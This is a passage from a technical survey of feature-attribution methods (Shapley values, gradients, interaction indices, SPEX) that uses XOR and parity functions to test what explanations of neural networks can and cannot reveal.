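These calculations hold for the product formula, but a trained network can differ from it between the corners of the cube, because parity defines the output only at the corners and training on bits doesn't directly constrain the points in between. The two-neuron XOR network, for instance, computes |x₁ − x₂|. This function has a crease at 11, so its gradient is undefined there, and software that treats the slope of ReLU at zero as 0 returns a gradient of zero for both inputs. The product formula for XOR in 0/1 notation is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, and its gradient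 at 11 is −1 for both inputs.

Another XOR network has zero gradient on all four strings. It passes each input through c(x) = ReLU(2x − ½) − ReLU(2x − 3/2), which is 0 for x up to ¼ and 1 from ¾ upwards, before taking the difference. The network still gives the right answers, but a tiny change to either input has no effect. As *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes, large enough ReLU networks can reproduce any piecewise linear function, so a network can compute XOR correctly with any gradient at a given string. A gradient measured there partly reflects how training happened to set the network's outputs for inputs between 0 and 1.

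Different attribution methods often give similar scores because they share the same axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers three. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the output minus the baseline's output. Sensitivity requires a variable that never affects the output to score zero. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two functions to be the same weighted sum of their scores. The paper proves that, for smooth functions, any method satisfying all three gives the gradient at a chosen point, multiplied by the input minus the baseline, plus a remainder. Under an additional continuity condition, the function's maximum curvature limits the size of the remainder, which is zero for a linear function. For XOR, the gradient is zero at the midpoint (½, ½), so if we choose that point, the whole explanation comes from the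 remainder.

### What the scores preserve and what they lose

Shapley values with random hidden bits identify S. On any string, every bit in S scores f(x)/k and every other bit scores zero. The other bits score zero because, in this version, a variable that never changes the prediction always has a Shapley value of zero, a property that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls uninformativeness. A researcher who didn't know which 3 of 40 bits a network used could identify them from a single exact explanation.

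However, someone who can run the network on chosen strings can find S with less computation by starting with any string and flipping each bit in turn. If the network computes parity correctly, the output changes for exactly the bits in S. With 40 bits, this takes 41 evaluations.

The researcher can't use the scores to predict what happens when bits change. On 101, with S = {1, 2, 3}, each bit scores +1/3. Hiding any one bit lowers the expected output from 1 to 0, and hiding more makes no further difference. If the scores were separate contributions, hiding one bit would lower the expected output to 2/3, and hiding two would lower it to 1/3.

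Different rules can also produce the same scores. AND, majority and parity of three bits all return 1 on the string 111. With outputs written as 0 and 1, their Shapley values on that string are as follows.

| Rule | Score of each bit, random hidden bits | Score of each bit, all-zeros baseline | Output after 1 flip | Output after 2 flips | Output after 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 7/24 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
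| Majority | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With random hidden bits, majority and parity have identical scores, although flipping one bit reverses parity and leaves majority unchanged. With the all-zeros baseline, all three functions have the same scores. Any method, not just Shapley values, gives these scores if it divides the difference between the output and the baseline completely among the bits and treats interchangeable bits alike. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports a related criticism, that making the scores add up in this way may be undesirable when variables interact.

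A researcher could discover the rule by collecting explanations of many strings and noticing that the scores change sign whenever a bit in S flips. But the output changes sign on the same strings, so once S is known, the researcher could find the pattern from the outputs alone.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same kind of failure extends far beyond parity. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. In their definitions, a method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of one variable each, every variable gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

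The user wants to know about the model's counterfactual behaviour, or how its output would change if the input were slightly different. For example, would a higher credit score raise the predicted chance that a borrower defaults? The theorem compares two possible behaviours within a distance δ of the variable's current value, such as a rising output and a falling one. It assumes that the baseline distribution also includes values outside this range, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that follow either behaviour within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy this richness condition when the behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

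Suppose a model f has one variable, the input is 0, and the baseline distribution is uniform between −1 and 1. Completeness makes the score equal to f(0) minus the average of f over this distribution. Let f(x) = x between −0.2 and 0.2, so that the output rises around the input. If f is high enough further out, the average exceeds f(0) and the score is negative. If f is low enough further out, the score is positive. Both signs are also possible when f falls around 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any score and any local behaviour allowed by the richness condition, some model has both.

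No rule for interpreting the scores is therefore guaranteed to beat random guessing. Suppose a rule uses the score to decide whether increasing a variable raises or lowers the output. Its worst-case accuracy over all models where the output rises and its worst-case accuracy over all models where it falls add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. A positive score does not necessarily mean that increasing the variable raises the output, and a score of zero does not necessarily mean that the model ignores the variable.

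This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply to every model. Linear models don't meet the richness condition, and all the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues test recover their behaviour exactly. The plain gradient, which is not a complete method, also reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. But complete methods can also fail on models that are neither rare nor contrived. For the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the score's sign differs from the slope's more than a quarter of the time under a mild condition on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in most of their tests on trained networks.

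The theorem doesn't apply directly to bits, because it assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but a bit has only two. If a model's only input is one bit, there are no distant values to offset the model's local behaviour. With a uniform baseline, the bit's score is half the difference between the current output and the output after a flip, so the score determines the effect of the flip. With several bits, the other bits can offset the local behaviour, which is why majority and parity have the same scores on 111.

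Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model on altered inputs. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten variables can move the output by more than 1%. If the model's output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 evaluations detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For parity, one evaluation answers a question about one particular change to a string. Testing every possible change to k bits takes 2ᵏ evaluations and still produces only a table of outputs, rather than a statement of the rule.

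### Do Shapley values find the relevant bits?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make another criticism of Shapley values, based on logic, in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a set of bits sufficient if fixing those bits at their current values keeps the output the same, whatever the other bits are. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. A bit is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

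They then look for Boolean functions on which Shapley values conflict with this definition when the hidden bits are uniformly random. One such function returns x₁ if x₃ = 0 and x₂ if x₃ = 1. On the string 111, the output is 1. The minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so all three bits are relevant, but their Shapley values are 0.125, 0.375 and 0. Revealing x₃ after x₁ alone lowers the expected output by ¼, revealing it after x₂ alone raises it by ¼, and revealing it otherwise has no effect. The changes cancel, much as they do for XOR with the all-zeros baseline.

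In another example, the output is 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 0. On 1111 the output is 0, and changing x₄ would not change it, because none of the first three bits is 0. Bit 4 is therefore irrelevant, but it has the largest score, about 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. Its score is positive because x₄ = 1 makes an output of 1 possible on other strings, and the Shapley value averages over those strings.

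Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such conflicts occur in functions of arbitrarily many bits, but they don't show that the conflicts are common. They prove that a relevant bit scores zero in at least 14 of the about 4.3 billion functions of five bits. They describe their bounds as fairly loose, so the true number may be much larger. NeurIPS rejected the paper in 2023, and they recommend that readers consult the public reviews.

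The conflicts also occur in functions with more than two output values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a model of two bits that returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it returns 3/2 when x₂ = 1 and −1/2 when x₂ = 0. On the string 11, x₁ alone guarantees the output, but it scores zero and x₂ scores 0.25.

Defenders of Shapley values can answer that the scores were never meant to measure relevance in this sense. *Null importance* (2026) points out that a Shapley value of zero doesn't imply that a variable contributes nothing, and that the meaning of zero depends entirely on the value function. It distinguishes a variable's average contribution across all sets of revealed variables from the effect of removing it from the full model. In the two-bit example, x₂ has no effect when x₁ = 1 but affects the output when x₁ = 0,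 so its positive score breaks none of Shapley's axioms.

This reply successfully defends the mathematics, but it doesn't help a user who takes a high score to mean that a variable was needed for this particular output. Huang and Marques-Silva quote a statement from earlier work that a feature with no influence on the prediction will score zero, which encourages that reading. The two sides disagree about whether an explanation of one output should depend on what the model does with other inputs.

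*The Explanation Game* (2025) rejects the existing versions of SHAP where rigour matters, but proposes a new way to compute Shapley values for explanations. Létoffé and colleagues attribute SHAP's misleading scores to its value function and survey a replacement based on sufficient sets.

Parity passes the critics' test. The only minimal sufficient set is S itself, because any hidden bit of S could reverse the output. When the hidden bits are random, every bit in S has the same nonzero score and every other bit scores zero, so none of the conflicts arises. A value function based on sufficiency wouldn't add much either. If v(T) is 1 when T is sufficient and 0 otherwise, each bit in S scores 1/k on every string. These scores no longer change sign when a bit flips, but they would be the same for any rule in which all k bits are needed to guarantee the output.

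## How do attribution methods score when the right answer is known?

Researchers usually judge attributions by indirect measures. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 such measures. Data labelled by a Boolean rule allow a more direct test. The experimenter trains a model on the data and checks whether the inputs in the rule get the highest scores.

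An attribution method can do badly on such a test for three reasons. The model may not have learned the rule. The model may have learned it, but the method may give high scores to the wrong inputs. Or the method may find the right inputs, but its scores can't show how they combine, as happens with parity. Most benchmarks are designed to catch missed inputs, and some also confirm that the model learned the rule, but few test whether the scores show how the inputs combine.

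### Networks that compute a formula exactly

In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) trained ReLU networks with 12 input bits to 100% accuracy on Boolean formulas, to make sure that the networks had learned the rule. They then explained the output on all 4,096 possible strings. In one test, which repeats a 2020 experiment by Tritscher and colleagues, an explanation passes only if the top-scoring inputs are exactly the relevant ones. An input is relevant if it decides the value of the AND, OR or XOR that it feeds into. The table gives the share of strings on which each method passed.

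| Method | AND | OR | XOR | (x₁ XOR x₂) AND (x₃ XOR x₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 99% | 99% | 100% | 64% |
| DeepLIFT | 96% | 81% | 83% | 73% |
| Shapley values | 88% | 88% | 69% | 54% |
| Saliency (size of the gradient) | 84% | 74% | 68% | 77% |
| Input times gradient | 14% | 64% | 20% | 31% |
| KernelSHAP | 7% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

B-ReX, the paper's own method, hides groups of inputs and searches for small combinations that change the output. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those on a reference input. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of partly hidden inputs.

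Because the networks were perfect, the failures come from the methods or their settings. Exact Shapley values with random hidden bits would identify the inputs of XOR on every string, so Shapley values themselves don't explain a score of 69%. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues blame sampling, because an XOR input raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others, so the estimate depends heavily on which contexts the software tries. A fixed baseline could also lower the score. KernelSHAP fails almost as badly on AND as on XOR, so XOR can't be the main reason for its low score.

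A second test used random formulas with 3 to 10 variables and a finer standard, the degree of responsibility. An input's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before changing that input can reverse the output. The test measures how far a method's scores diverge from these values, with 0 for a perfect match. On ten-variable formulas built from AND and OR, the average divergence was 0.046 for B-ReX, 0.075 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for Shapley values. When the formulas could also contain NOT and XOR, the averages rose to 0.072, 0.105 and 0.269, respectively. B-ReX has an advantage here because, unlike the other methods, it is designed to estimate responsibility.

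Even an attribution that perfectly matched the ideal explanation wouldn't reveal the rule. On the string 111, every bit has a responsibility of 1 under AND and parity, and ½ under majority. The divergence compares only proportions, so the ideal explanation gives each bit one third under all three rules.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) came closer to testing whether scores express a rule. It extended the logic-gate datasets of *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) to 21 arrangements of AND, OR and XOR gates, and added inputs that never affect the label. The main results use only the networks that reached 100% test accuracy, about three quarters of the total. A method fails on a string if it scores any needed input below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. Averaged over all the datasets, the 14 methods failed between 26% and 53% of the time, and integrated gradients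 did best.

A separate test averaged the scores that each input value received for each class, added up these averages for a given string, and checked whether the totals predicted the network's output. The totals from integrated gradients were right only 50% of the time, so the method that was best at finding the needed inputs gave scores that were almost useless for reconstructing the answer. The best result for any method was 69%.

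Every method had difficulty with datasets that contained XOR gates. Some failure was inevitable in the reconstruction test, because no sum of separate contributions can compute XOR. Schwenke and Atzmueller define XOR as exactly one true input, which differs from parity when a gate has three or four inputs. With three random bits, the output is 1 half of the time if x₁ = 0 and a quarter of the time if x₁ = 1, so a single bit helps to predict it. They also suspect that XOR is rare in images and text, where classes mostly combine alternatives (OR) into patterns (AND). They argue for this but did not measure it.

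### XOR among irrelevant inputs

Papers that introduce a new method often use XOR as a first test. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (2026) uses 500 samples of 50 binary inputs, two of which determine the label. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which turns a trained network into a logic program, uses 1,000 samples of ten numbers between 0 and 1. The label is the XOR of the first two numbers after rounding or, in a harder version, the parity of the first three. The logic program and SHAP picked the same top inputs. *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023) uses 1,000 samples to test XOR combined with other nonlinear rules, and concludes that new methods need standardized tests before users can rely on them.

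*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential noisy version of XOR. Each input is ten independent numbers from a normal distribution, and the label depends only on the product of the first two, with e^(X₁X₂) as the odds of one class. That class is therefore more likely when X₁ and X₂ have the same sign, and less likely when their signs differ. Chen and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers and explained its output on 10,000 examples. They compared their own method, L2X, with SHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT and two gradient methods. L2X trains a second network to select the inputs that carry the most information about the model's output.

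The measure was the median rank each method gave the two relevant inputs, which is 1.5 if it ranks them first and second. L2X, DeepLIFT and SHAP tied for best on XOR, even though Chen and colleagues designed L2X to avoid the assumption that inputs contribute separately, while DeepLIFT and SHAP make it. The tie isn't surprising, because a ranking tests only whether the scores identify the relevant inputs, not whether they express the rule.

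Chen and colleagues assume, based on the network's error rate, that it had learned to use the right inputs and ignore the rest. The error rate is weak evidence for this because the labels are so noisy that even a predictor that used the correct rule would be right only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a method gave X₇ a high score, we couldn't tell from the error rate alone whether the method was wrong or the network used X₇.

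Yoon and colleagues reused this XOR in 2019 to test INVASE, a method that selects a different set of inputs for each example. In some of their datasets, an eleventh input acts as a switch. If X₁₁ is negative, the label follows the XOR rule, and otherwise it follows a rule that uses four other inputs. *Hide&Seek* (2026) tests a newer method on the same data and points out a flaw in the scoring. Counting the switch, three inputs are relevant when XOR applies and five when the other rule does. A method that must always select five inputs therefore makes at least two wrong choices whenever XOR applies, so even a perfect ranking has a false-discovery rate of 40% on those examples.

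*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) warns that methods trained to select inputs can also score well by encoding the prediction in the selection itself. Suppose a selector for XOR may show only one of the two bits. If it shows x₁ whenever the answer is 1 and x₂ whenever the answer is 0, a second network can tell the answer from which bit is visible, although neither bit alone predicts it. A test that measures only how well the selected inputs predict the output would give this selector a high score, but comparing its selections with the known set {1, 2} would show that one input is always missing.

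### XOR in images

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a visual version of XOR. Each 64 × 64-pixel image contains a T-shaped block near the top left and an L-shaped block near the bottom right. Each block is either added to the noisy background or subtracted from it. The label is 0 if both blocks have the same sign and 1 if their signs differ. In the linear version, each image contains only one block, and the label indicates which one. In both versions, the important pixels are all those where either block can appear.

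Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each version and type of background, and compared 16 attribution methods. On XOR, a fully connected network and a convolutional network both reached at least 99.9% accuracy, so poor explanations of XOR can't be due to a failure to learn it. On the linear version, their accuracy ranged from 86% to 100%. The comparison between XOR and the linear version is not fully controlled, because Clark and colleagues adjusted how strongly the blocks stood out to keep accuracy above 80%, and the blocks had two to five times as much weight in the XOR images as in the linear ones.

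On the linear version, the methods generally performed about equally well whichever network they explained. On the nonlinear versions, the scores varied more and no method was consistently best. On XOR images with smooth, correlated backgrounds, nearly all the methods did worse than a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector that doesn't use the network. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods designed to recover the signal in the data, did best on XOR. Clark and colleagues say this is because the two methods learn the complete pattern, since both blocks are present in every XOR image. A method may therefore score well by finding the blocks without showing how the network uses them.

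One of the measures is also too lenient for XOR. It divides the importance inside the blocks by the total importance in the image, so a method isn't penalized when the network uses only some of the important pixels. But a method that highlighted the T and ignored the L would get a perfect score of 1, even though no network can solve the task from the T alone. Clark and colleagues also report two measures that account for missing pixels. None of the three measures tests whether the explanation shows that the signs of the blocks must be compared.

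### Explaining the data or explaining the model

A trained model may not follow the rule that generated the labels in its data. The best linear fit to XOR data is a constant, so an attribution of zero to both inputs is correct for the model but wrong for the data. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020) built an experiment around this distinction in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*.

In one experiment, XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, was trained on 10,000 samples of two random bits labelled with their XOR. The model classified a validation set perfectly. SHAP gave both inputs a score of 3.19, but XGBoost's built-in importance gave one input a score of 1 and the other 0. The built-in score measures how much accuracy improves when a tree splits the data on an input. Splitting on either bit first improves nothing, because both halves still contain equal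 numbers of 0s and 1s. Splitting on the other bit then separates the labels completely, so that bit receives the entire score because it was split second.

The model had learned the rule, so the lopsided score came from the attribution method. But because the data contained no irrelevant inputs, the experiment can't show whether SHAP would have distinguished them from relevant ones. The equal scores don't identify the rule either, because the inputs of AND are also interchangeable.

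Fryer and colleagues also calculated Shapley values without a model, using distance correlation in place of a model's output. Distance correlation measures statistical dependence and is zero only if two quantities are independent. The label's distance correlation is 0 with either bit alone and 0.53 with the pair, so each bit scores 0.265. A researcher can check whether a model learned the rule by calculating such values for both the true labels and the model's predictions. Fryer and colleagues did this for a linear regression on data that contained a product of three inputs, two of them random bits. The predictions depended more on the third input and less on the two bits than the labels did, which showed that the regression had missed the interaction.

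Benchmarks that take their ground truth from the data can mark an accurate explanation of a model as wrong. In the XAI-TRIS images with smooth backgrounds, a pixel just outside a block carries no information about the label, but a network can use it to estimate the background and subtract it. Clark and colleagues count any importance given to such a pixel as an error, because people often expect an explanation to identify what is related to the label. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same images to test explanations against that standard. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues think an explanation should instead report whatever the model uses, including spurious clues. They object that the ground truth in many earlier benchmarks for tabular data was defined without looking at the model.

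XOR and parity reduce the problem if the bits are uniformly random and the labels have no noise. A network that ignores even one relevant bit is right only half the time, so high accuracy on new strings proves that it uses all of them. An accurate network may still respond to irrelevant inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller note that changing one will probably alter a network's numerical output slightly, even if all its answers are correct.

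Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead derive the correct scores from the trained model, by removing one component of the input at a time and recording how much the output changes. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each dataset with a model whose formula is known and calculates the correct attributions relative to a baseline. Both approaches base the correct scores on the model, but the scores also depend on how an input is removed. If removing an input means setting its bit to 0, any XOR input that is already 0 gets a "correct" score of zero, just as it does under Shapley values with an all-zeros baseline.

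## Do interactions or logical rules explain parity better?

Attribution scores can identify the bits in S, but they can't express the rule that combines them. Other kinds of explanation use terms that involve several inputs, such as "x₁ and x₂ are both 1". Many of these can express parity exactly, but the number of terms needed depends on the kind of term used. Parity on 20 bits takes one term of some kinds and more than a million of others.

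### How long an explanation of parity has to be

In the Fourier expansion, parity on k bits is the single product χ_S. The same function can also be a weighted sum of ANDs. With bits written as 0 and 1, the AND of several bits is their ordinary product, and the sums for two and three bits are

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + 4x₁x₂x₃.

On 111, the second sum is 3 − 6 + 4 = 1, and on 110 it is 2 − 2 = 0. The general formula comes from replacing each ±1 bit in the product by 1 − 2xᵢ, which makes parity ½ − ½(1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂)…(1 − 2x_k). When this is multiplied out, the AND of each group of m bits has the coefficient (−2)^(m−1), which is never zero, so the sum has 2^k − 1 terms. No shorter sum of ANDs exists, because each function can be written as one in only one way, as Patel, Strobel and Zick note in *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020).

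Rule-based explanations often take the form of an OR of ANDs, in which each AND is a clause and bits can be negated. For three bits, the rule is

Three bits have odd parity exactly when (x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND NOT x₃) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃) OR (NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃).

If a clause left out a bit, flipping that bit would reverse the parity but leave the clause true. Every clause must therefore include all k bits, which makes it true of only one string. Since 2^(k−1) strings have odd parity, the rule needs 2^(k−1) clauses. A decision tree has to test all k bits on every path for the same reason, so it needs 2^k leaves.

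Most of that tree is duplication. After any number of tests, the only thing that matters is whether the count of 1s so far is even or odd. A machine that reads the bits in turn can manage with two states, "even" and "odd", if it switches state at every 1. (If irrelevant bits are mixed in, it must also keep track of its position to know which bits to skip.)

| Vocabulary | Size for k bits | k = 3 | k = 20 |
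|---|---|---|---|
| Products of ±1 bits | 1 term | 1 | 1 |
| Machine that reads bits in turn | 2 states | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted sum of "at least j bits are 1" | k terms | 3 | 20 |
| OR of ANDs | 2^(k−1) clauses | 4 | 524,288 |
| Weighted sum of ANDs | 2^k − 1 terms | 7 | 1,048,575 |
| Decision tree | 2^k leaves | 8 | 1,048,576 |

Logical rules give shorter explanations for some other functions. The AND of k bits is a single term when written as a sum of ANDs, but its Fourier expansion has 2^k terms. An explanation can therefore be long because the function is complicated or because the explanation's vocabulary doesn't suit the function.

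Rules get shorter when they can refer to other rules. An OR of ANDs needs 32,768 clauses to compute the parity of 16 bits. Now split the bits into four blocks of four. For each block, eight ORs joined by AND can express "this block is odd", and another eight can express "this block is even". That makes 64 OR gates. Eight AND gates then cover the combinations in which an odd number of blocks are odd, and a final OR gate joins them. The whole circuit has 73 gates in three layers.

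With a fixed number of layers, though, the number of gates an AND/OR circuit needs to compute parity still grows faster than any power of k, as Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in *Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (1984). Johan Håstad's *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* (1986) showed that with d layers the number of gates must grow exponentially in k^(1/(d−1)), which is √k for three layers.

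A method that explains networks with AND/OR rules nested to a fixed depth therefore can't explain a large parity briefly, however well it searches. The theorems don't rule out short rules for small k, and parity on three bits takes four clauses, which are quite readable. Adding XOR to the vocabulary allows a short rule for any k, but the method's designer has to know to include it beforehand.

### What interaction indices detect

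Interaction indices extend Shapley values from single variables to groups. Suppose the variables in T are already visible. The interaction of i and j is then

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T),

which is the effect of revealing both minus the sum of their separate effects. Larger groups use the same pattern of alternating signs. An index averages this quantity over the possible sets T. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set equal weight, and the Shapley interaction index gives every size of set equal weight.

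With an all-zeros baseline, each bit of XOR has a Shapley value of zero on the string 11. The interaction of the pair is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, so a pairwise index reveals a joint effect that the separate scores don't show.

The same index fails on three-bit parity. On 111, the interaction of bits 1 and 2 is −2 when bit 3 is hidden and 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +2 when it is visible. The average is zero, and the same holds for every other pair. Only the interaction of all three bits is nonzero, at 4. On 110, bit 3 already equals its baseline value, so bits 1 and 2 score −2, just as in XOR. A researcher could thus find a strong pairwise interaction on one string and none on another, even though the network applies the same rule to both.

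As with Shapley values, the result depends on how hidden bits are treated. If they are random, every pair in S has a Shapley interaction of f(x)/(k − 1) in the ±1 notation. The index then identifies the right bits for any k, but it splits one k-way interaction among many pairs.

A pairwise index can also miss interactions in functions much easier than parity, such as majority. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) reports that the Shapley interaction index of a majority function is zero for every pair. For a majority of three bits on the input 111, with an all-zeros baseline, bits 1 and 2 have an interaction of +1 when bit 3 is hidden, because both are needed. When bit 3 is visible, either one is enough, so their interaction is −1, and the index averages the two values to zero.

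The Shapley–Taylor index, which that paper introduces, limits explanations to a chosen maximum order. Groups below that order keep their coefficients from the sum of ANDs, and the coefficient of each group above it is shared among the groups of maximum order inside that group. The scores then add up to the output minus the baseline's output. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the scores of the Shapley interaction index no longer add up to this difference once interactions are included. For XOR on 11, that index gives 0, 0 and −2, which add up to −2 even though the output equals the baseline's. The Shapley–Taylor scores are 1, 1 and −2, the coefficients of x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

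The table compares the indices on the string 111, using an all-zeros baseline. AND, majority and parity have identical Shapley values in this case. The Shapley–Taylor scores go up to order two.

| Rule | Shapley interaction of each pair | Shapley–Taylor score of each bit | Shapley–Taylor score of each pair | Interaction of all three bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −2 |
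| Parity | 0 | 1 | −2/3 | 4 |

The pairwise Shapley index is the same for majority and parity on this string, and the Shapley–Taylor index is the same for AND and majority. The three-way interaction is different for each of the three rules.

Explaining parity on k bits through interactions requires the interaction among all k bits. The Fourier argument against additive explanations also applies to sums with terms for every group of up to k − 1 bits, so such sums predict parity no better than a constant does. Patel and colleagues show that the Banzhaf interactions of a given order are the leading coefficients of the polynomial of that order that best fits the model. For parity, these are all zero below order k, and the single interaction at order k is (−2)^(k−1) on a string of 1s with an all-zeros baseline. For ten bits it is −512, even though parity's output is always 0 or 1.

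### Scoring a group as a unit

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) avoids dividing credit among interacting variables. The method splits the variables into groups such that the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and gives each group a single score. To find the groups, it checks whether the effect of changing two sets of variables at once equals the sum of their separate effects. If not, it halves one of the sets and tests each half, until it has found the individual variables that interact. This takes on the order of n log n tests for n variables.

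One function used to test Shapley Sets is 2·sgn(X₀) + sgn(X₁X₂X₃) + sgn(X₄X₅X₆), where sgn is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The last two terms are three-bit parities of the signs. Shapley Sets grouped the variables correctly and had an average error of 0, compared with 1.143 for Shapley values. However, the comparison favors Shapley Sets, because the "correct" score of each variable was defined as the value of its whole group. Shapley values divide that value among the group's variables, so they were bound to do worse.

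The grouping test can also miss the interactions in parity. On three bits, changing the string from 000 to 111 changes the parity by 1. Changing only bit 1 has the same effect, and changing only bits 2 and 3 has none. These two effects add up to the effect of changing all three bits, so the test finds no interaction between bit 1 and the other two. For two uniformly random strings, the test detects the interaction only if bit 1 differs between them and an odd number of the other relevant bits differ too, which happens a quarter of the time. Repeating the test with 20 random pairs of strings lowers the chance of a miss to about 0.3%.

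If the test succeeds on a network that computes the parity of 3 bits among 40, the method returns S as one group and gives the 37 other bits scores of zero. That's a better description than three equal scores, because it shows that the bits act together. But the description would be the same if the network computed the AND of those bits. Sivill and Flach acknowledge that a single score for an inseparable function such as X₁X₂X₃ isn't useful as an explanation.

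### Searching for interactions in language models

A 100-word text has more than 75 million groups of five words. Methods that score every group of up to d inputs take time that grows as n^d, where n is the number of inputs, and in practice they handle only around 20 inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reached about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions are large.

SPEX explains one text at a time. It treats each word as a bit that records whether the word is visible or masked, so the model's output on masked copies of the text is a function of n bits and has a Fourier expansion. A Fourier term for several words depends on whether an odd or even number of them are masked. For example, in "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods give "never" and "fails" each a positive score, but SPEX finds an interaction between them, since masking "never" alone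 makes the sentence negative. Double negation resembles parity because two negatives cancel.

SPEX finds the large Fourier coefficients in four steps:

1. It draws eight random masks and combines them by XOR in every possible way. It runs the model on the resulting 256 masks, and does the same for two more random draws.
2. It applies a Fourier transform to each batch of 256 outputs. Each resulting number is the sum of the coefficients of many different groups of words. If large coefficients are rare, most of these sums contain at most one.
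3. It repeats the runs with the same positions switched in every mask. This reverses the sign of a group's coefficient exactly when an odd number of its words are switched. The pattern of signs over several such shifts therefore identifies the group. The shifts come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX needs only about 5·log₂ n of them to identify groups of up to five words.
4. It subtracts each term it has found from the other sums that contain it. This can leave new sums with only one large coefficient, so it repeats the search until it finds no more.

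Step 3 works like Gaussian elimination on a sparse parity, but uses shifts instead of examples. For a text of 93 to 215 words, the whole procedure takes 31,488 runs of the model.

Kang and colleagues search for Fourier terms rather than ANDs because model outputs are noisy. A Fourier coefficient is an average of outputs, so small errors stay small. Computing the coefficient of an AND of ten words means adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, and the errors can accumulate. Once SPEX has found the Fourier terms, it can convert them into ANDs or any of the indices above.

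Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They ran the model on random masks and fitted gradient-boosted trees, as XGBoost does, to the results. They then converted the trees into Fourier terms, kept the largest, and sometimes re-estimated the coefficients by regression. About 200 terms were enough to match the full set's accuracy on movie reviews and image captions.

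The conversion starts from the leaves. At each split, it takes the average of the two branches and adds half their difference multiplied by the ±1 bit that the split tests. A tree for XOR that tests x₁ first has the branches +x₂ and −x₂. Their average is zero and half their difference is x₂, so the result is x₁x₂. The tree's four leaves become one term, as do the 2^k leaves of a tree for parity on k bits.

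The trees have to find the interaction first, though. They choose one split at a time, and no first split improves the prediction of a parity. Butler and colleagues chose trees because interactions in the models they studied were hierarchical, meaning that a large interaction usually came with large coefficients for the smaller groups inside it. In 20 samples from each of two tasks, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one word or image patch from a large interaction also had coefficients among the largest. A parity has a coefficient for the full group but none for the smaller groups inside it, and the trees did poorly when Butler and colleagues tested them on sums of ten random five-way parities. ProxySPEX therefore saves computation by relying on models not behaving like parity.

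### Are the interactions few and simple?

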